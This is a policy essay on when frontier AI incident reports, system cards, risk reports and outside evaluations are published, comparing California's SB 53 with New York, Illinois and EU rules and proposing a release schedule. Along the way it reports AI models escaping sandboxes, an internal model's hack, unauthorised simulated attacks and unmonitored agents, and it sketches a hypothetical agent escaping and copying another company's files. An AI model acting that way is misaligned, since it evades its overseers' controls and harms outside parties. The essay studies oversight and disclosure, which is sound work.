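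Illinois adds an annual audit of each developer's safety practices by an independent outside body (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). An auditor with adequate access could check whether a company's public documents match its internal records long before those records became public. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required similar audits starting in 2030, with a summary sent to the Attorney General within 30 days, but the Legislature removed the audits before passing the bill. That version also exempted the summaries from the records act, so the public could not have requested them.

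### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers. The EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply, gives more exact deadlines. The July 2025 version allows 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

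Applied to an incident that a developer discovers on 10 January 2027, the four sets of rules give these dates:

| | Deadline | First report due by |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 25 January |
| New York | 72 hours | 13 January |
| Illinois | 72 hours | 13 January |
| EU, under the code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 12 to 25 January |

Under the code, developers should also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This is a clear improvement on SB 53, under which a developer "may" amend its first report if it learns more. California could therefore receive a hurried report on the fifteenth day and no correction.

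The AI Act gives the public less access than it gives regulators. Rules protecting trade secrets and other confidential material cover the information that developers submit, and those rules set no date for publishing it. Under the code, developers publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. California requires developers to publish a transparency report by deployment, whether or not this is necessary to assess or reduce such risks.

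The Hugging Face hack also showed that it is unclear what the EU requires developers to report. Fischer and Presta note that the hack arguably fell outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because it did not cause death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission's non-binding guidelines do include cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the hack anyway, but the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. A regulator with a confidential report can see what is missing and ask for it, but California had no report to assess.

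*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief, identified two other gaps. The EU doesn't require independent outside investigations of incidents or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. A developer can therefore report an incident promptly to the AI Office without other companies learning how to avoid the same mistake.

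### Voluntary reporting in Washington

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report breakouts. In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. According to Hoefer, the guidance covers significant actions an agent takes without instruction that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses.

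This describes the Hugging Face hack much better than anything in SB 53 does. The guidance also asks companies to preserve evidence and keep tamper-resistant logs, which would make any later release more useful. But the guidance is voluntary, and the channels it creates are for sharing information with the agencies.

Federal rules could also reduce what California learns. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own incident rules if the federal standards are equivalent or stricter. The federal document doesn't have to require developers to send reports to California. The office's annual report covers only incidents it has reviewed, so it could omit some incidents if developers used the federal option. To keep its count complete, the office would need to get copies of the incident reports from federal agencies.

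### The arguments over confidential filing

Confidentiality makes the most sense in the first days after an incident. A company may not yet know how its model escaped, which other systems it reached or whether the same method still works. Publishing an early report could mislead readers and help attackers. OpenAI apologised for its handling of the Australian breach and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A company will find it easier to share such findings early if only officials can read them at first.

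Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. Hoefer points out that a good incident report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. These details help people prevent the next incident, but they could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company that expects its report to appear in a newspaper will have its lawyers write it, and the engineers who read it may learn less.

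The exemption in SB 53 protects candour less than it seems to. State officials can pass an incident report to other agencies, and those officials include the Attorney General, who enforces the law. The exemption also covers only requests for the state's records, so a court can still order a company to hand over its own documents in a lawsuit. To encourage early and candid reporting, GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which shield a company from some consequences of what it reports. These would address the fear of punishment directly, without requiring the report to stay secret forever.

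The best argument for publicity is what happened after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. Other developers quickly identified similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang. A confidential report to one state office probably wouldn't have had this effect, because the other companies wouldn't have known what to look for. The office could have warned them, but SB 53 doesn't require it to. Some companies may also have known about their incidents already and disclosed them only because OpenAI had made disclosure less embarrassing, which would be another benefit of publicity.

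GovAI observed that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by developers, hacked companies and government evaluators. Despite the reporting laws, outsiders still depend on someone choosing to disclose an incident. Secrecy also makes it hard to judge how the state handles the reports it receives. If the Office of Emergency Services ignored a clear warning, only the few officials with access to the report would know.

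Most arguments for confidential filing concern the period soon after an incident, so they don't justify an indefinite exemption. Five years later, the developer may have withdrawn the model, fixed the weakness and settled any lawsuits. Some details could remain dangerous, such as a sandbox escape that still works. But to protect them, SB 53 keeps the whole report exempt, including the date of the incident and the developer's name.

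### Proposals to change the law

California's own plans would give more new information to the state than to the public. On 18 September 2026 Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked officials for recommendations on extending the definition of critical safety incidents to a range of loss-of-control events, including those large developers had recently reported. It also asked whether independent organisations should verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file.

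The state released its recommendations on 18 November. As set out in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

- expand incident reporting;
- have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies;
- require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment;
- let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency;
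- allow limits on models that can design their own successors without human input, and require more transparency about this risk.

The announcement gives no date for making incident reports public. A wider definition would add cases like the Hugging Face hack to the annual totals. That would be progress, but the individual reports would stay secret unless the Legislature also changed the exemption. Independent verification would help more with the documents companies already publish, since readers currently have to trust the companies' own summaries.

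*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study from the same month, also focuses on what reaches the government. It describes SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma in which governments that regulate AI too early may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and must strengthen its ability to check companies' claims. Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the result, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

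The argument about evidence also supports eventual release, because university researchers and rival developers could then check whether the state had drawn the right conclusions from the incidents, as economists did with the Federal Reserve's loan records. They can't check this using anonymised totals.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, compares the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a reasonable case for making companies publish their safety commitments while leaving them some freedom in how to meet them. But the public can hold companies to those commitments only if it eventually learns of violations, and at present violations are the part of the record most likely to stay confidential.

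Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the Legislature wants incident reports to become public eventually, it would be wise to say so before developers file many more. Developers might otherwise claim compensation for reports filed under the current exemption, as Monsanto could for data it submitted under a promise of secrecy. Applying a release date only to new reports would largely avoid that dispute, but reports on the first year of incidents might then stay confidential.

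## When AI developers publish evaluation results

California requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish much more, usually on the day of release. Most of it appears in a system card (also called a model card), which describes a model's evaluations, their results and the safeguards the developer has added. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to more than 70 pages, on subjects from jailbreaks to how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. But developers also withhold findings, and they rarely say when they will release them.

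### System cards and launch dates

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling the first version experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI published the model card for Grok 4 six weeks after releasing the model. People were using both models before they could read how the developers had tested them.

OpenAI and Anthropic published evaluation results much faster in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the same date. Anthropic announced its latest models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed their system card two days later in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

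| Model | First release | Card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Late March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About three weeks |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Six weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 26 June 2026, limited preview | 26 June 2026 | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Early September 2026, in stages | 3 September 2026 | A day at most |
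| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November 2026 | By 11 November 2026 | Two days at most |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | None |

The 2026 rows cover only two companies, so they don't show that the whole industry has become faster. But the law has changed for all large developers. In California, calling a model experimental would probably not excuse a three-week delay now.

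A system card is more useful if it comes out at the first stage of a gradual release, because an outside researcher who finds a gap in the tests can raise it before most people have access. If everyone gets the model on the day the card appears, any objection comes after the decision to release it. When OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), only a small group of partners could use the model, and the company expected to release it generally in the following weeks. The interval was shorter for GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), selected organisations received it first and paying ChatGPT users were due to get it within days.

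Developers also sometimes correct or expand cards after publishing them. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview the day after publishing it, partly because the card had attributed another model's words to Mythos. The executive summary of the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 rated alignment risk "low" for 16 days before Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" to match the rest of the document. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that seeing no failures in a test doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. Both companies list such changes by date.

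Developers publish some findings after a model's system card. Anthropic promised that a separate report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations using it would follow "shortly after" the model's launch. It gave no exact date but published the report on 10 February 2026, according to its policy page (2026).

### Reasons for withholding results

Developers mainly withhold results that could help somebody misuse a model or help a competitor. Suppose a company tests whether its model can help someone make a virus more dangerous. An attacker would learn very little from the overall score and more from the questions, and the model's best answers could serve as instructions. The company can publish the score immediately and still have good reason to keep the answers secret for as long as the instructions would work.

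Publishing the questions could also spoil the test, but this justifies withholding them only while the developer still uses the test. A test may not stay in use for long. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its best internal benchmarks were struggling to keep up with its models. When the developer retires a test, it could publish the questions that are harmless in themselves.

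Commercial reasons are harder to assess from outside. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed commercially sensitive information where the public benefit of publishing it did not justify the loss. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 used almost the same test. Anthropic's current rules give reasons for redaction in a list that is explicitly incomplete: protecting intellectual property, public safety, personal privacy and legal obligations. Anthropic still aims to minimise redactions, but the rules mention weighing its interests against the public's only in the instructions for outside reviewers.

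### Who reviews Anthropic's redactions

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out Anthropic's current voluntary rules on catastrophic risks. Under these rules, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the risks from all the company's released models and from any internal models it judges significantly riskier than those in earlier reports.

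Anthropic says it will disclose every redaction in the public version and try to give a brief reason, though it warns that this will often be "very high-level". The notice of a redaction can be just as uninformative. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 report lists one appendix only as "Appendix redacted", and its position just before an appendix on protecting the models' weights is at most a hint about its subject.

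At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. This is a useful check because a badly misleading redaction would be hard to hide from that many people. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. But employees must still keep the redacted material confidential, and many would lose money if a disclosure hurt the company.

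Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only if a report meets two conditions:

- It covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Such a model could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or have contributed to a doubling of the pace of AI progress.
- The redactions leave out so much that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right.

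GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy, called the first condition a very high bar. Until a model meets it, Anthropic doesn't have to commission a review, even if it publishes a report that readers can't properly assess. Anthropic's leaders also decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review since April 2026. It had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

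If a review takes place, the rules are fairly strong. The reviewer receives the report with only the redactions Anthropic needs for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer has to say whether the redactions are justified and whether any of them matter to a disagreement with the company. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic.

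Anthropic has also had reviews that its policy did not require. The evaluator METR (2025) judged the redactions in the pilot report justified on balance. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages of the February 2026 report that the public could not see, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR said it had tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on private evidence.

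The policy sets no expiry date for redactions and does not require anyone to reconsider them. A training-method description that Anthropic redacted in 2026 can therefore stay secret long after the company stops using the method. Even a ten-year limit, like the one on confidentiality claims for chemicals, would give the public a chance to see the description eventually.

### Findings about models that stay inside the company

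A model that is never released has no launch date to prompt a card. Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 revealed two such models. The company described the stronger one, Model 2, as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and said staff used it heavily to write software and generate training data. It did not plan to release Model 2. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8% in a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

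The report described the situation on 15 July and was published 30 days later, the longest delay that Anthropic's policy allows. Mowshowitz said the delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

Anthropic's policy also sets a deadline that applies between regular risk reports. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has already analysed publicly. For example, if engineers start using a new model on 1 February 2027 and the company reaches that conclusion on 15 March, the analysis is due by 14 April, ten weeks after use began. If the company never reaches that conclusion, it doesn't have to publish anything about the model, even in its regular risk report.

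This still improves on waiting for a launch, because it covers models that may never have one. The weakness is that the period starts with Anthropic's own judgment. A deadline that ran from the first large-scale internal use would be harder to postpone, but it would also require reports on models that turned out to pose no new risk.

Regular reports can also reveal failures unrelated to a particular launch. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic failed to run its filters against biological weapons on conversations with contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious disclosure in the August report. The public learned of the gap roughly four months after it ended and more than a year after it began. Disclosing it while it was still open could have shown people where to get around the filters, but that reason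 for delay no longer applied once Anthropic had closed it.

OpenAI's cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 each include a section on the company's internal use of the model before release. OpenAI publishes these sections only when it releases the model, so they don't cover models it decides to keep internal. OpenAI's full technical report on the Hugging Face hack, which did cover an internal model, came out on 26 August 2026. Members of Congress then asked Anthropic, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, to commit to a similarly detailed report on three incidents of its own, along with METR's full findings, and to give a date.

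### The six-month embargo at Google DeepMind

Developers can also delay research papers, which often explain a method or weakness in more detail than a system card. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also said the company had made it harder to get papers approved. Google DeepMind replied that it was committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

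Six months is short compared with the delays for chemicals or clinical trials, and it gives a company time to use a discovery in its own products first. Delaying a paper about a faster way to train models does the public little harm. A paper about a safety problem is different because other developers may have the same problem and could spend those six months building on a flawed method.

The embargo was also an internal rule, so outsiders can't easily tell when it starts, which papers it covers or whether the company has since changed it. When a paper appears, readers don't know whether it was just finished or was held for months. And if the company decides after six months not to publish, outsiders won't know the paper existed. Project Zero's early announcements of software flaws avoid this problem.

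### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators can provide some of the independence that a developer's own card lacks, but their right to publish depends on how they get access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, test it and publish the results without the developer's permission. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has done this kind of work on the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Evaluators need a developer's cooperation to study its unreleased models or internal records, and they usually have to accept the developer's terms.

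METR has published the terms of its most extensive recent assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic used its redaction rights to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

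These terms are much better than silence, because a reader knows that evidence is missing, roughly what kind it is and how much the conclusions rely on it. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts might interpret it differently, so later publication would be especially valuable. Anthropic's commercial reason for the redactions should also weaken fairly quickly, yet the published terms give no date for releasing any of the evidence.

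Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached its threshold for faster AI progress, though it was less confident than before. METR later published its disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this view on 5 November, four days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

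AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. It can publish unwelcome results. On 28 September 2026, for example, it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models. That doesn't prove AISI can publish everything it finds, because outsiders wouldn't see a result that a developer had persuaded it to drop. An evaluator that relies on voluntary access also has to consider whether a harsh report will lead the developer to withhold its next model.

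On 1 December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reported that both models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. By then, GPT-6.2 Astra had been out for two weeks and GPT-6 Astra for almost three months.

| Outside finding | Model or report public | Finding published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 10 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 30 days |
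| METR on Anthropic's August risk report | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 days |
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 days |
| AISI's network test, GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 89 days |
| AISI's network test, GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 14 days |

Careful testing and writing take time, and an evaluator may start only after the launch, so these waits don't necessarily mean that a developer held anything back. METR (2026) also reviewed a second version of the sabotage report, which Anthropic was expected to revise. Whatever the cause, people deciding whether to use a new model have to rely mainly on the developer's account for the first few weeks.

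Some outside findings appear on launch day, inside the developer's card. The GPT-6 Astra card has sections on tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, another evaluator, and the Mythos 5.2 card includes a METR report on the model's capabilities. Publishing this way is fast, but the developer controls the document. As with the FDA's rejection letters, readers would be safer relying on the original report, which the evaluator could publish on the same day.

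### Delays with and without an end date

Developers have given an end date for three of the nine delays below.

| What the public waits for | Stated end |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's regular risk reports | Every three to six months |
| Anthropic's analysis of a significantly riskier internal model | 30 days after the company decides that it is one |
| Some Google DeepMind papers | Six months, as reported in 2025 |
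| The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | No date |
| The Opus 4.6 sabotage report | "Shortly after" launch |
| Redacted passages in Anthropic's risk reports | None |
| Evidence redacted from METR's assessment | None |
| A full report on Anthropic's three incidents | Apparently none when members of Congress asked |
| The methods behind the December 2026 cryptography findings | None |

The sample is small, and most of it comes from Anthropic, partly because Anthropic publishes enough about its procedures to be examined. A company that issued no risk reports would have no redactions to count. The missing dates also matter more in some cases than in others. The Gemini card and the sabotage report both came out within weeks, but the redacted passages may never be published.

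Anthropic's two deadlines apply to producing a new document, not to publishing the material the company removes from it. Readers can therefore predict roughly when the next risk report will appear, but not when the company will publish the parts removed from the last one.

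## Choosing release dates for AI evaluation and incident data

Choosing when to release passages that developers now redact means weighing the harm publication could still do against the use people could still make of the information. Both change over time. A simple mathematical model illustrates how they interact, but its numbers are invented, so it doesn't give the right delay for any real document.

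### An illustrative formula

Let L be the harm from publishing a document today. The harm shrinks at a rate of a per month as competitors catch up and developers fix weaknesses, so releasing the document in month T does harm of L·exp(−aT). Secrecy has a cost too, because people can't use the document while they wait. That loss starts at h a month and shrinks at a rate of b, and by month T it adds up to (h/b)(1 − exp(−bT)). The total cost of release in month T is therefore:

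L·exp(−aT) + (h/b)(1 − exp(−bT))

In the first month, waiting removes roughly aL of harm and loses roughly h of public use, so it is worth waiting if aL is greater than h. If a is also greater than b, the benefit of waiting shrinks faster than its cost, and eventually another month is no longer worthwhile. That point is the best release date:

T = ln(aL/h) / (a − b)

In this example, L = 100 and h = 4 a month. The harm halves every 6 months, so a is about 0.116, and the public's use of the document halves every 12 months, so b is about 0.058. The best release date is then about 18 months after the document was written.

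| Month of release | Remaining harm | Lost public use | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 12 | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| 18 | 13 | 45 | 57 |
| 24 | 6 | 52 | 58 |
| 36 | 2 | 61 | 62 |
| Never | 0 | 69 | 69 |

The total hardly changes between 12 and 24 months, so a legislature whose half-life estimates are roughly right could pick a round number in that range without losing much.

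When a document's usefulness to the public fades faster than the harm from publishing it, the choice is between releasing it now and never. With the half-lives swapped, the harm takes 12 months to halve and public usefulness takes only 6. If h is still 4, the total loss is 100 for immediate release and 35 for permanent secrecy, and every further month of waiting lowers it. If the document is more useful, with h at 20, permanent secrecy gives a loss of 173 and immediate release is better. The formula still gives a date, about 21 months, but it is now the worst one, with a total loss of 188. By then the public has lost most of the benefit, and publication still does some of the harm.

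The formula does not account for the way harm often disappears all at once when a developer ships a repair, so an event may be a better end point than a date. It also leaves out how people behave when they expect publication, and it gives a company's losses the same weight as the public's. It is still useful as a first test of whether the reason for keeping a finding secret will fade before the reason for wanting the information.

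### Different dates for different information

The answer varies within a single report, because its parts lose their sensitivity and their usefulness at different speeds.

| Information | How fast the harm from release fades | How fast public use fades | Sensible timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | There is little harm to begin with | Quickly, since people choose a model soon after launch | Immediately |
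| Test method | When the developer stops using the test | Slowly, since researchers can build on it | After a delay |
| Hazardous detail | On repair, or never | It varies | After a repair, if one is possible |
| Incident facts | Within weeks, once the developer has closed the gap | Fairly quickly, since other companies may have the same gap | Soon after containment |
| Internal-use findings | Perhaps over a year, as competitors catch up | Quickly for policy, slowly for research | Conclusions now, evidence later |

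A headline result, such as a score and a sentence on what it means, might cause harm of only 10. With the half-lives from the first example, aL is then 1.2, well below h, so there is no reason to wait. The facts of an incident might cause harm of 30 that halves every month while the developer repairs its systems. If the public's use of those facts starts at 10 a month and halves every year, the best release date is about five weeks after the incident.

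Hazardous detail is anything that would help someone repeat an attack. Some of it becomes safe very quickly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug at Anthropic that left the work of some AI agents unmonitored. The evaluator METR found it while working inside the company, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. After that, the description was mainly a lesson for other developers. A fix like this can't make a weapon recipe safe to release. In the first example, a permanent harm of more than 12 units, on top of the harm that fades, would make secrecy less harmful than release on the best date.

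Release dates are hardest to choose for findings about models that developers use internally. A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs the evidence now, but the training methods it reveals may stay valuable to competitors for a year or more. Delayed publication doesn't help with that decision, though a researcher studying how AI progress accelerated can wait.

### How quickly AI findings go out of date

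The speed of AI progress affects both half-lives. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

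| Delay | Doublings | Growth in time horizon if the trend continued |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 18 months | 5 | 32 times |
| 10 years | 33 | About 10 billion times |

The last row, which is not a forecast, shows that a ten-year period like the one for chemical names is much too long for readers who want to know what current AI models can do. A test result from a year ago describes models with about a tenth of today's time horizon. An old reassuring result could mislead readers who apply it to a newer model, so every released file should clearly state the model tested and the test date.

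The doubling time seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Even a 10% longer doubling time would leave three doublings in a year. The time horizons were less certain, and the reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the trend.

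Progress on ordinary work may be slower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times the task length OpenAI reported and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. If progress on ordinary work is slower, findings about AI's performance in real workplaces would stay relevant for longer than benchmark scores.

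Faster progress doesn't always justify earlier release, because it can make old results less useful to the public as well as to competitors. If the secret in the first example halved in value every 3.6 months and its value to the public still halved every 12 months, the best release date would move from 18 months to about 12. But if its value to the public also halved every 3.6 months, never releasing the data would be best with these numbers.

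Evaluation and incident data can remain useful in lawsuits long after newer models come out. Someone harmed by a model in 2027 may need to show what its developer knew that year. But the time limit for suing may run out before the data is released, so a release date can't replace a court's power to demand documents earlier.

Old files also let people check past assurances. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which had read both versions, calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and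 suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was not false, but the private report gave a different impression, so comparing the two will still be worthwhile in 2028.

Researchers could also use old results to improve their tests. Suppose several developers' models passed the same containment test before launch, and two of the models later broke out of their sandboxes. With the original questions and transcripts, researchers could find out whether the test was too easy or measured the wrong thing. The age of the data is an advantage here because they need results from before the incidents.

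### A sample schedule

Published proposals for AI reporting cover who should receive information in more detail than when secrecy should end. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) leaves open whether disclosure should come a set number of days or weeks before or after deployment, or when a model reaches some level of capability or risk. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators working inside a developer publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would restrict what the developer could redact, but they don't specify when a redaction should expire. AI safety researchers have also informally discussed letting companies wait a few months before reporting on internal models.

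The schedule below combines parts of arrangements used in other fields. Its 18-month period comes from the invented example, so the exact periods matter less than how they fit together.

| Information | What the public gets first | Presumptive release date | Outer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | The full result, at launch or 90 days after the test, whichever is sooner | The same | The same |
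| Test method | The name and purpose of the test, within 15 days | 18 months after the test | 5 years |
| Hazardous detail | A notice that the developer is withholding something, and why | 30 days after a repair, otherwise a review every 12 months | None |
| Incident facts | A minimal record, 15 days after discovery | 90 days after discovery | 1 year |
| Rest of the incident file | The same minimal record | 18 months after the incident | 5 years |
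| Internal-use findings | The conclusions, within 30 days | 12 months after the finding | 3 years |

The developer would first file everything with a regulator, without redactions. The filing would be due within 15 days of an evaluation or internal-use finding, or within 72 hours of discovering an incident, and the developer would have to correct the first version later. The minimal record would show the presumptive release date, so anyone could see when the developer missed it.

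To extend confidentiality, the developer would have to apply 60 days before the release date, identify the exact passages and explain what harm their release would still do. A renewal would last up to 12 months, and the regulator would publish each decision with a short reason. If the developer didn't apply, the file would become public. If the regulator hadn't decided by the release date, it would have 60 more days before everything except hazardous detail became public. This limit would prevent the regulator from prolonging secrecy indefinitely by delaying its decision, which EPA can do.

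Some events would bring the release forward:

- the developer retires the test or withdraws the model;
- the same information becomes public in another way;
- another company has a similar incident;
- the regulator decides that people need the information to protect themselves.

The maximum confidentiality periods would start on the date of the test, finding or incident itself. Developers would have to keep the original records until the whole file was public.

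METR found that some passages Anthropic removed from its October 2026 assessment were hard even to describe without revealing sensitive information. In such cases, the regulator should be able to approve a vaguer entry in the minimal record, as long as it still shows that a file exists and when the secrecy ends.

### One evaluation and one incident

In this example, a developer tests whether a new model can help a beginner break into a hospital's computer network. The model succeeds in some attempts.

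| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The developer finishes the test |
| 16 March 2027 | Deadline for giving the regulator the full file and publishing the minimal record |
| 1 May 2027 | The model launches, and the developer publishes the headline result and a warning to hospitals |
| 1 March 2028 | The regulator reviews the transcripts of the remaining attacks and withholds three that still work |
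| 3 July 2028 | Last day to ask for more time on the test method. The developer applies because it still uses the test |
| 1 September 2028 | The regulator extends the secrecy by 12 months, but only for the questions in use |
| 10 January 2029 | The developer retires the test |
| 9 February 2029 | The remaining harmless questions become public, 30 days after the test's retirement |
| 1 March 2029 | The regulator reviews the three transcripts again |

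Hospitals get the warning when the model becomes available to attackers. By February 2029 the scores will describe a model more than six doublings old, but other researchers will then be able to judge whether the test was any good. The three transcripts may stay secret for many years, but the public will know that they exist and that somebody checks them every year.

The incident begins on 5 April 2027, when an agent that the developer uses internally escapes its sandbox and copies files from another company.

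| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 April 2027 | The developer finds the escape in its logs |
| 23 April 2027 | Deadline for telling the regulator and the other company |
| 5 May 2027 | The minimal record appears, with the dates of the incident and its discovery, the kind of failure and whether it affected outsiders |
| 19 July 2027 | The developer publishes the facts, including what the agent reached and what the company has changed |
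| 12 November 2027 | A second developer reports a similar escape, so the regulator sends the technical account to every large developer |
| 12 December 2027 | The technical account becomes public, after the developers have had 30 days to fix the weakness |
| 5 October 2028 | The rest of the file opens, with the names of junior staff removed |

Even the minimal record shows that the developer took 15 days to notice its agent had escaped. Under SB 53, by comparison, a qualifying incident appears only in an anonymised annual report. The second escape matters more than the timing, because it shows that a weakness one company treated as its own problem was shared.

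### Objections to delayed release

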